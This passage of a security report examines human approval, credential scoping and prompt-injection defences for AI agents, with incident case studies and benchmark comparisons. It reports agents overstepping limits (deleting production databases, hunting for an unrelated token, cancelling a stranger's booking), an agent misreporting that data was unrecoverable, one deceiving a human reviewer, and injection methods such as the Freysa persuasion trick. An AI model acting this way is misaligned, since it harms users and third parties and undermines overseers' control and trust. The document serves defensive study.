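Anthropic's controlled study is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a finance clerk would be with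 the company's money. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Even so, the set-up alone is unlikely to explain such a low rejection rate.

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do, so reading it carefully wouldn't have helped much. (Some reports involved both.)

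People outside the software industry also approve a lot of overreach. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, including seven that went beyond the user's request. Yan compared three arrangements:

- Participants who decided on every action approved 40 per cent of the overreach.
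- In a second group, a reviewer model handled the routine actions and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that were overreach. The participants approved 46 per cent of those seven.
- A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In the end, 60 per cent of the overreach went ahead, mostly because they approved it when asked.

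In the first group, 11 of 34 people let the assistant buy a 25-dollar airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, and 12 let it read their bank transactions. Some of them may have liked the idea, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment ended, which weakens comparisons with that group. The second group's result is still a warning for anyone who plans to have a model refer hard cases to a person, because the model referred every case of overreach and people approved almost half of them.

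### What the approver has to see

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better prompt helps. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

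They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, divided them among four versions of the approval screen and gave each person six harmful and six legitimate requests:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
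| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped, but people took about twice as long to decide. The summary's benefit over the plain log is uncertain because the study was small and the plausible range for the difference includes zero. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

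Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original instruction word for word and taking the details of the action from trusted records, not from the agent's description. The screen should also state the combined effect of the steps and link to the evidence. For the invoice, it could show:

```
Request:    "Pay the invoice that arrived this morning"
Payment:    4,200.00 EUR to the account ending 7716
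On file:    the account ending 3000
Source:     the new number appears only in the invoice
Undo:       unlikely once the bank has sent the money
```

The agent's own description might have been "Pay invoice 1187 to our regular supplier", which leaves out the only detail that matters.

The last line of the screen follows Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that tools make clear whether an action is reversible. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They also warn against turning repeated approvals into a standing permission, since the user may just be tired. They suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, after the clerk refuses a payment, the agent might try to pay the same account by another route.

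### Tying the approval to the payment

An approval protects the company only if the software makes the payment the person approved. With most of the flaws Santos-Grueiro collected, the software could do something the person had not approved.

European banks have a rule against this, known as dynamic linking. When a bank has to check a customer's identity for an online payment, it must show the customer the amount and the payee and create a single-use code specific to those two details. Changing either detail makes the code invalid. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority applies the same rule in its *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*.

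The rule is looser for a batch of payments, where the code has to cover the total and the list of payees but not the amount each payee receives. An agent could move 1,000 euros from one supplier's payment to another's without changing the total or the list. A company that approves a whole payment run should therefore tie the approval to the payee and amount of every payment.

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a similar method for any action that needs a secret, such as a bank key. It works in three steps:

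1. The agent writes out one exact operation, such as a payment of 4,200 euros to a particular account.
2. The user reviews the operation on a trusted device and signs it. The signature covers a fingerprint of the operation and a fresh value that prevents anyone from reusing the approval.
3. A separate program, the custodian, checks the signature, carries out that operation and gives the agent only the result.

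Like a credential broker, the custodian keeps the bank key away from the agent. But it stores the key encrypted, and only the user's approval supplies what the custodian needs to decrypt it. If the user approves a payment to the attacker's account, the custodian will still make it.

An approval can also go out of date, as in the rest of Santos-Grueiro's cases, so the payment service should check the ledger again just before it pays. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording an identifier for each approval and how many times the software has acted on it, so an auditor can find any approval that was used to pay twice. They cite a study in which existing agent logs rarely included approvals.

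### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

Defenders of human approval can accept most of this evidence and still argue that companies ask for approval too often and for the wrong things. Anthropic's usage data gives them some support. Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of whole plans. Many of those plans may be rejected over how to do the work rather than over safety, but the higher rate suggests that people read them.

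Fewer requests would also give a person time to review each one carefully. The median review time with Hossain and colleagues' best screen was 33 seconds. At that rate, a person would need about 92 hours to review all 10,000 actions in the earlier example, but only one hour to review the 109 that the reviewer model stopped. The person would never see the one harmful action that the model allowed, so the company should send the riskiest payments to a person even when the model allows them.

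In accounts payable, the riskiest step is often changing a supplier's bank details. European banking rules reflect this by requiring a bank to check a customer's identity when he adds someone to his list of trusted payees, but letting it skip the check for later payments to that payee. A company could similarly have a person confirm every change to the supplier table and let the agent pay accounts already in it, within the limits on amount. There would be far fewer changes than payments, and the person could confirm each change by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had, which neither the agent nor the reviewer model in these examples can do.

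## What has gone wrong in deployed agents

Phoning suppliers, narrowing token permissions and repairing APIs all take staff time, so a company has to decide which to do first based on what usually goes wrong. Researchers who work on prompt injection worry most about attackers, while others worry more about overreach by the agent itself. Many engineers blame excess authority and missing checks, problems that often predate the agent.

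Reports of real failures can test these views, although the reports vary a lot in quality.

### PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS keeps its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

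The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day. As Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of disk storage. To do that it needed a Railway token, so it went looking for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent one request, which in simplified form was:

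```
to:       Railway's API
token:    the one from the unrelated file
command:  volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored its backups of the volume in the same place.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix.

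When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Crane and Railway both confirmed to ABC News that the data was recovered on Sunday (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, said his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Those 30 minutes don't include the earlier period when the rental firms were working without their records.

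Later coverage is unreliable on some details. Leib describes Sunday as the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday, but Crane's post places it on a Friday afternoon. Leib also calls Cursor a Railway product, which it isn't. Crane quotes a public reply that Cooper made soon after the deletion, but later in the same post he complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. Crane was writing during a crisis, so his post is better evidence of what happened to his company than of what Railway was doing about it.

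### What Railway's token allowed

Railway's account agrees with Crane's about the request but not about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything, and that nothing had warned him when he created his. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that customers could limit a token to one workspace or one project. PocketOS had the broadest kind, a token for the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's set-up process didn't make the right scope obvious.

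That reply is only partly convincing. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* points out that even Railway's narrowest ordinary token allowed any action within one environment, so a token for changing domain settings in production could also delete production volumes. A narrower token might have kept the agent out of other projects, but PocketOS could not have created an ordinary token limited to changing domains.

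Both sides agree that the API lacked a safeguard. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway's documentation mentioned this. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replied that deletion through the API was permanent and had no grace period. PocketOS got its data back because Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, but Crane's post had millions of views by then, and a customer with less publicity might not get the same result.

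Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API. Crane had asked for something stricter, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Abdelwahab notes that automated programs rely on the API to carry out commands immediately. A confirmation step would interrupt these programs whenever they delete something, while a delay lets them keep working and still gives the customer time to notice a mistake.

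Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives agents short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. This is probably safer than keeping a token in a file, but it would not have prevented this deletion, because the agent called the API directly and could have done so even if PocketOS had also set up the MCP server.

### What the agent's confession is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken several of its rules. Crane called this a written confession, and many news reports repeated it.

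The agent's reply is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model generates an explanation as it does any other text, by continuing from its context, which by then contained the rules, the deletion and an angry user's question. The model could have written a convincing list of broken rules whether or not those rules had affected its earlier choice. A command log is better evidence because it records what the agent did, though it can't establish why either. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, either of which might have been able to examine the session independently.

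In its confession, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands, so the rule was probably in its context when it sent the request. Crane concludes that instructions in a prompt are only advice and that the API and the token system have to enforce the limits. The incident supports his conclusion, whatever the agent's reasons were.

### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

A similar case occurred earlier, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose product builds applications from written requests. Fortune reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

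The freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the database. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* adds that Replit used a single database for previews, testing and live data, so an agent developing the application worked directly on the records the application's users would see. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the customer's claim that the agent had deleted production data.

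The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. It had also told him that it panicked when a query came back empty, and newspapers quoted this as the reason for the deletion. That explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because nobody could test it and the agent was wrong even about something as easy to test as whether a backup would work.

The lasting damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. Heise reports that the records were real but the application was a demonstration, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, for which Replit promised to compensate him. Believing the false claim about recovery could have done him more harm, because he might have rebuilt the database by hand or let the backup expire. After an accident, someone other than the agent should find out what can be recovered.

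Replit's main remedy was to separate the databases. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* says the company announced its changes within 72 hours and restricted the agent to the development database by default. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, while the published application connects to the production one. Masad also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything, which Lemkin had tried to achieve with a written instruction.

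### The gym booking

Andrew Bird of Melbourne asked an agent to book his gym classes. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, a program that lets people give tasks to a model through a messaging app. It found that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Later, when Bird was fourth on a waiting list, he asked whether the agent could move him up. It cancelled the first person's place on the list and told Bird he was now third.

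While trying to book a gym class, Bird's AI agent removed a stranger from a waiting list, though some reports say it removed someone from the class itself. Bird asked the agent to put the person back, but it couldn't. He then had it write to the gym's software provider about the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*.

The agent had only the access of an ordinary gym member. Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym* explains that the API apparently checked a user's permission to make a booking but not to cancel one. Any member with some technical skill could have done the same.

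Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, treats the case as a real example of a problem he used to describe hypothetically, in which a genie grants a wish in a way the person didn't want. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) presents it as a warning about overreach, with billions of agents perhaps soon testing every loophole they meet. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, also describes it as a shortcut that met the request but conflicted with what the user meant. It advises people to limit agents to low-risk tasks and review what they do, and companies to check their software for such flaws. The advice about low-risk tasks would not have helped Bird much, because booking a gym class already looks low-risk.

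His question was also ambiguous. Someone fourth on a waiting list can usually move up only if someone ahead leaves, so an agent that treats the question as an instruction has few honest ways to follow it. A clerk who asks an agent whether it can "get this invoice paid today" creates a similar problem if the invoice still needs a manager's approval.

This report has the weakest evidence of the three. The incident happened in April 2026 but became widely known only in August, when ABC News in Australia reported it. Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, says that Bird had deleted his blog post about it and declined an interview. The software company wouldn't discuss security matters, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*. The public evidence for the missing check is therefore mostly the agent's message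 to Bird, as he relayed it. ASD's notice cites the ABC report and adds no new investigation, so the number of outlets covering the story doesn't make it more certain.

### Attackers who took money or access

Nobody attacked the agents in those three cases. In other cases, attackers have taken money and data from systems that use agents, though not always by misleading a model.

In November 2024, the makers of a game named Freysa gave an agent control of a pool of cryptocurrency and told it never to send the money to anyone. Players paid a fee for each message they sent to persuade it otherwise. After 481 failed attempts, a player convinced the agent that its function for approving transfers was meant for incoming payments, then offered to contribute to the pool. The agent called the function and sent him the whole pool, worth about $47,000.

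The transfer is public, so there is little doubt that it happened. But it is weak evidence about companies, because the players had permission to attack and could win a prize, and the game would have been pointless if fixed software had blocked every transfer. It still supports the earlier warning about attackers who can keep trying.

AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency and has its own wallet, lost about 55 ether in March 2025, then worth roughly $106,000. Its operator said a thief had broken into the dashboard that controls the agent and queued instructions there. Because these appeared to come from the agent's owner, training it to resist instructions from strangers would not have helped. This account comes from the operator, who might prefer to blame a break-in rather than an easily manipulated agent, though either would reflect badly on the operator.

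The largest theft involved no decision by a model. Drift is an AI chat assistant for sales teams, owned by the software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to their records in Salesforce, a customer database service. In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens from that connection to copy data directly from Salesforce. Google security researchers who investigated said the thieves searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys, and estimated that the thefts might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, which stopped further access through them but could not recover the copied data.

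An ordinary business application with the same tokens would have been just as exposed. But AI products give companies a reason to create many such connections, and one supplier may hold the tokens of hundreds of customers. Similarly, attackers who broke into the company that hosts the accounts-payable agent could use the bank credential without sending the agent an invoice.

None of these cases involves a finance department's agent making a fraudulent supplier payment, the main example in discussions of this subject. The closest are AIXBT and Freysa, agents that held cryptocurrency with few of the controls banks apply.

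### Which controls would have helped

The table shows how the controls from earlier sections would have affected these cases. "Prevented" means the control would have stopped the harm if the company or user had set it up properly. "Reduced" means it would have made the harm smaller or less likely. The table omits Freysa because any control that reliably stopped the payment would also have ended the game.

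| Case | Narrow credential | Rule on each call | Check at the database or API | Tracking of data sources | Isolation | Approval by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Prevented | Reduced | Reduced | Nothing | Prevented | Reduced |
| Replit | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Nothing | Prevented | Reduced |
| Gym booking | Nothing | Prevented | Prevented | Nothing | Nothing | Reduced |
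| AIXBT | Reduced | Prevented | Prevented | Nothing | Reduced | Reduced |
| Salesloft Drift | Reduced | Nothing | Reduced | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

These ratings are judgements, and some depend on details. For PocketOS, a token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, but Railway would have had to offer one. A sandbox could have hidden the file that contained the token or blocked the connection to Railway. A rule on tool calls is rated only "reduced" because the agent sent its request as a typed command, so the rule would have had to recognise a deletion inside a string of text. The API is rated "reduced" because of the 48-hour delay that Railway later added. The text-message confirmation that Crane wanted would have counted as approval by a person, and that person might have agreed to the deletion.

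A narrow credential wouldn't have helped at the gym, because an API that doesn't check who may cancel a booking is unlikely to check what a token permits. Bird could have set a rule on his own side that let the agent cancel only his own bookings. Few people would think to write that rule for a gym, so in practice the check belonged in the gym's software.

In AIXBT's case, a fixed list of payees would have stopped the theft only if the thief couldn't edit the list from the same dashboard. Keeping less money in the wallet would have limited the loss. With Salesloft Drift, the thieves bypassed the agent, so controls on its behaviour would not have stopped them. Tokens bound to their holder would have been harder to use elsewhere, unless the thieves had also stolen the private keys. Salesforce could have limited how much data a connection could copy, or which network addresses could use it.

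Tracking data sources would not have helped in any of the cases in the table, because no document or email misled the agent in them. The list is too short to be a good reason to dismiss the method. Researchers demonstrated an attack on Supabase's MCP server that worked through text in a support ticket, which is the kind of attack this tracking is meant to stop.

The cases best support the view that excess authority and missing checks are the main danger. In the three accidents, the agent did something nobody had asked for, but it could do harm only because another system allowed it. The companies' responses also fit this view. Railway changed its API and Replit separated its databases, and both changes will also stop a careless employee or a faulty script. These responses are weaker evidence, though, because companies naturally fix what they control, and neither company makes the model that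 wrote the commands.

Overreach still matters more than that view suggests. The gym's API may have had the same flaw for years without anyone using it. At PocketOS, the agent searched for a credential nobody had given it. Least privilege normally covers the permissions a company gives a program, but an agent that searches for tokens also has the permissions of every token it can find.

People who worry most about attackers can reply that published cases make attacks look rarer than they are. A founder who loses a database may write about it to pressure a supplier, but a company that has paid a fraudster has less reason to tell anyone. It may also record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud without asking whether an agent was misled. In addition, attackers target systems that have access to money, and many agents have only recently gained that access.

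### What incident counts leave out

Public databases collect such cases, but their totals can't show how often agents fail. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, but that count includes AI harms of every kind from all the years the database covers. Nobody knows how many coding agents worked on company systems that Friday without deleting anything, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

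The entries can also go out of date. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports the loss of all backups and significant data but not the recovery two days later. An analyst using such entries to count permanent data losses would wrongly include this one.

These databases are much more likely to include dramatic failures than dull ones. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, while the other Railway customer's question got one reply on a support forum. If an agent pays the same small invoice twice, probably nobody will post about it, because the supplier refunds or credits the payment. Duplicate payments could easily cost companies more in total than deleted databases do, and case reports would not show it.

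In controlled tests, researchers do record how many times they ran an agent. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs of agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to an SC Media columnist. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. But these tests were meant to reveal bad behaviour, so 19 in 122 is not an estimate of how often agents would take unauthorised actions in an accounts department. A company could get a better estimate from its own records by counting the payments its agents tried to make, those its software refused and those its staff later had to correct.

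## How much the controls stop, and what they cost in completed work

Until companies publish such counts, most evidence about these controls will come from benchmarks, which are sets of simulated tasks and attacks. Supporters of rules outside the model cite benchmark results to argue that these rules stop nearly every attack with little loss of completed work. Sceptics expect that rules that strict will also block a lot of legitimate work. Benchmarks therefore report both the attack success rate (the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) and utility (the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes).

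### AgentDojo and its banking tasks

AgentCap, FIDES, ToolFence and ActGov all have results on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks across four simulated systems. Each attacked run combines a user task with an attacker's goal and hides an instruction to carry out that goal in something the agent will read. Suresh and Gao used a version with 949 attacked runs for AgentCap. A smaller version has the same user tasks but fewer attacker goals, giving 629 attacked runs.

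The smaller version pairs each of its 16 banking tasks with each of nine attacker goals, which gives 144 banking runs. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, and the agent has to find the payee and amount in it. In others, the agent schedules a payment or updates the user's details.

After each run, AgentDojo checks the simulated systems, rather than the agent's own account, to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker reached their goal. Both can happen in the same run, for example if the agent pays the bill and also sends money to the attacker.

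Costa and colleagues checked by hand the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful, and found that a policy had blocked the tool call in some of them. They also excluded attacks that only changed the agent's text, and attacks that used actions their policy allowed, such as sending a Slack message without a link. With FIDES enforcing its policies, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks and Costa and colleagues counted none. The correction is small, but it wasn't independent, because they designed FIDES.

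For payments, the mix of attacks in the benchmark matters more. Li and colleagues compared the tools needed for each user task with those needed for each attack. In 524 of the 629 runs, the attack needs a tool that the user's task does not. In only 85, the attack uses the same tools and changes an argument, such as the payee. (They couldn't classify the other 20.) The false notice of new bank details belongs with the 85, because the agent was going to call send_payment anyway. A defence that caught every attack with an extra tool but missed every changed argument would still stop 86 per cent of the attacks they classified. Changed arguments make up a larger share of the banking runs (42 of 144), so a separate banking score is more useful to a finance department than the total.

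### AgentCap with an older and a newer model

Suresh and Gao ran the benchmark with and without AgentCap, using the same attacks and model settings. They tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the newer GPT-5.4 with its reasoning setting at "none". They also used InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacked runs built on 17 user tasks. Its attacks try either to cause direct harm or to steal data.

| Measure | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with AgentCap | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with AgentCap |
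|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attack success | 45.63% | 5.09% | 33.23% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: user tasks completed under attack | 73.61% | 74.88% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent: attack success | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.95% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: user tasks completed under attack | 74.10% | 62.24% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

Without any attack, agents using AgentCap completed three fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o (3.1 percentage points) and seven fewer with GPT-5.4 (7.2 points). On InjecAgent, utility fell by 11.7 points with GPT-4o and 5.9 points with GPT-5.4. Suresh and Gao wrote the InjecAgent policy using the benchmark's record of which tool each task needs, which a company wouldn't have.

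Each AgentCap check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so its main drawback is the work it blocks. When it blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can return to the user's task or try another way. That may be why GPT-4o completed slightly more AgentDojo tasks under attack with AgentCap than without it.

The attacks that still worked with GPT-4o were ones that AgentCap's policies didn't cover. No attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4 under the same policies, so it must have ignored the uncovered attacks or failed to carry them out. That result therefore depends on both the model and the policies, and a company that used the same policies with a weaker model could expect some attacks to succeed.

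Suresh and Gao also tested Progent, in which a model drafts the rules for each task, against the same attacks. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 68.04 per cent of tasks under Progent and 78.35 per cent under AgentCap. The gap was wider under attack, at 59.64 per cent for Progent and 74.88 per cent for AgentCap, and more attacks succeeded against Progent. Progent's rules often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. AgentCap also had the advantage of policies written by hand for this benchmark.

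### FIDES, ToolFence, ActGov and CaMeL

FIDES is the clearest example of how a strict rule can reduce the work an agent completes. Costa and colleagues report averages over five runs with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without checks allowed 152 attacks by their corrected count, and FIDES with its policies allowed none. But when nobody attacked, the ordinary agent completed 98.8 per cent of the banking tasks and FIDES completed 52.5 per cent.

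A better model would not recover much of that banking work. FIDES deliberately blocks most of the 43.8 per cent of banking tasks in which the next action depends on the data, so it was already close to its limit of about 56 per cent. A company could reduce this loss only by changing the rules or the task, for example by having a person approve the contents of a file before the agent follows it. A better model did help with the travel tasks. FIDES completed 41 per cent of them with GPT-4o and 68 per cent with o1, a reasoning model that made better use of FIDES's variables, while the design would have allowed 90 per cent.

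ToolFence reduced completed work much less. Li and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, and attack success fell from 21.2 per cent to zero while utility without an attack fell from 66.3 to 64.3 per cent. They also removed parts one at a time, using a different benchmark and model. Without the checks on where arguments came from, attack success rose from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent. Without the isolated model that can grant a missing permission, attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed 35.8 per cent of tasks under attack instead of 44.3. These results support both sides of the earlier argument about who should write the rules, because the fixed checks provided most of the protection and a model's judgement recovered much of the lost work.

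That judgement takes time. In a sample of 200 AgentDojo runs, the average was 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL, which has a model write and revise a program for each task. An 82-second wait would be acceptable for a supplier payment due next week, but a customer waiting for a refund in a chat window might give up.

Zhang and colleagues used half of AgentDojo's attacked runs to develop ActGov's rules and the other half to test them. No attack succeeded with any of the four models. When there was no attack, the strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, completed 75.5 per cent of tasks with ActGov, down from 87.8 per cent without it.

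DeepSeek-v4-pro completed far fewer tasks when the rules had been developed on a different benchmark. AgentDyn's tasks are less predictable than AgentDojo's and sometimes require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. On AgentDyn, the model completed 76.7 per cent of tasks without a defence and 60 per cent with rules developed on AgentDyn, but only 10 per cent with rules developed on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, it completed 22.4 per cent with rules developed on AgentDyn. No attack succeeded when the rules came from the other benchmark. A company that gives its agent new kinds of work without revising the rules could likewise end up with an agent that is safe mainly because it can do very little.

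### Why the results are hard to compare

The table sets out the AgentDojo results side by side. The last column gives the change in tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System | Tested by | Model | Attack success, without and with the system | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | Suresh and Gao | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentCap | Suresh and Gao | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | −7.2 points |
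| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 152 attacks → 0 | −46.3 points in banking |
| ToolFence | Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | −2.0 points |
| CaMeL | Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | −23.2 points |
| CaMeL | Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0% | −67.4 points |
| Progent | Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0.8% | −6.2 points |
| ActGov | Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0% | −12.3 points |

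The table doesn't give a fair ranking of the systems, because the tests used different models, sets of runs and attacks. For example, Li and colleagues averaged results across six styles of attack, while Costa and colleagues chose one that is especially effective against GPT-4o. A defence also has fewer successful attacks to stop when 6.1 per cent succeed without it than when 45.6 per cent do.

CaMeL's two rows show how much the set-up matters. It lost 23 points in one test and 67 in the other, on the same benchmark. The designers of rival systems ran both tests, and Zhang and colleagues had to adapt CaMeL to fit their own test software. Neither figure reliably estimates how much completed work a company would lose if it installed CaMeL with care. But both are consistent with the FIDES results, which show that separating plans from untrusted data can greatly reduce how much work gets completed.

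Progent's results also depend on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents running on DeepSeek-v4-pro completed more tasks under Progent than under ActGov, but agents running on the small model GPT-4o mini completed 38.8 per cent under Progent and 61.2 per cent under ActGov. Progent has the agent's own model write its rules, so a weak model may write poor ones. If that explains the result, model-written rules should prevent fewer tasks from being completed as models improve.

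### Telling the model its limits, or hiding the tools

A simpler option is to tell the agent which tools it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) compared such instructions with a proxy that removes forbidden tools from the list before the model sees it. Uppala, an independent researcher, built the proxy himself. He made a catalogue of 507 tools and wrote 200 requests for which the most suitable tool was one the agent wasn't allowed to use. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue an urgent $5,000 refund.

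| Model | Forbidden calls with no guidance | With a written list of permitted tools | With forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

The written list helped all three models, but none followed it every time. Surprisingly, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, followed it better than Claude Haiku 4.5.

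The test was harsher than real use in one important way, because the models had to call a tool and could not refuse. In a separate test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With only the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for Llama. These requests differed from the first 200, so the results can't be used to correct the earlier rates, but they suggest that the forced choice explains part of Haiku's 11.5 per cent. All three models are small, and larger ones may follow a written list more closely.

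Removing tools had no consistent effect on how many permitted requests the models completed. Llama completed slightly more with the shorter list of tools than with the written instructions, while Qwen completed fewer (48.6 against 60.7 per cent). The proxy never refused a permitted call, and it added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request.

The zeros in the last column follow from the design more than from measurement, because a model can't choose a tool that is missing from its list, and the proxy refuses any call to a forbidden tool that the model names anyway. This is a good reason to hide the payment tool from an agent that only writes reports, but hiding it doesn't help with the accounts-payable agent, which needs send_payment.

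### What zero means

AgentCap's zero with GPT-5.4 is different, because it is an observation, and a rare failure might simply not have appeared. Suppose that each of the 949 attacked runs had the same chance *p* of letting the attack through, independently of the others. The largest *p* that would still produce no successes 5 per cent of the time is:

```
(1 − p)^949 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/949) ≈ 0.0032
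```

The result would therefore be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, about three in 1,000 such messages might work. The evidence for payments alone is more limited. A system that stopped all 144 banking attacks in the smaller version could still have a true attack success rate of about 2 per cent.

Even these bounds are too optimistic, because the runs are not independent. AgentDojo uses each user task and each attacker goal many times, and Costa and colleagues count 36 attacker goals in the whole benchmark. If runs with the same goal always ended the same way, the 949 runs would contain no more information than 36, and the upper bound would be about 8 per cent. The correct upper bound is probably between 0.3 and 8 per cent, but no one can calculate it from the published results.

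Suresh and Gao also ran each test only once. GPT-5.4 can give different answers to the same prompt, so a second run might change the result for several tasks. Chance could explain the loss of three tasks out of 97, but it is much less likely to explain the fall in attack success from 45.63 to 5.09 per cent.

The bound also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the benchmark, and that the policy will fit the company's tools as well as AgentCap's policies fit AgentDojo. A fit that close may be realistic for a finance department with three tools and one kind of task. ActGov's results on unfamiliar tasks are probably a better guide for an assistant that handles whatever employees ask.

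### Attackers who respond to the defence

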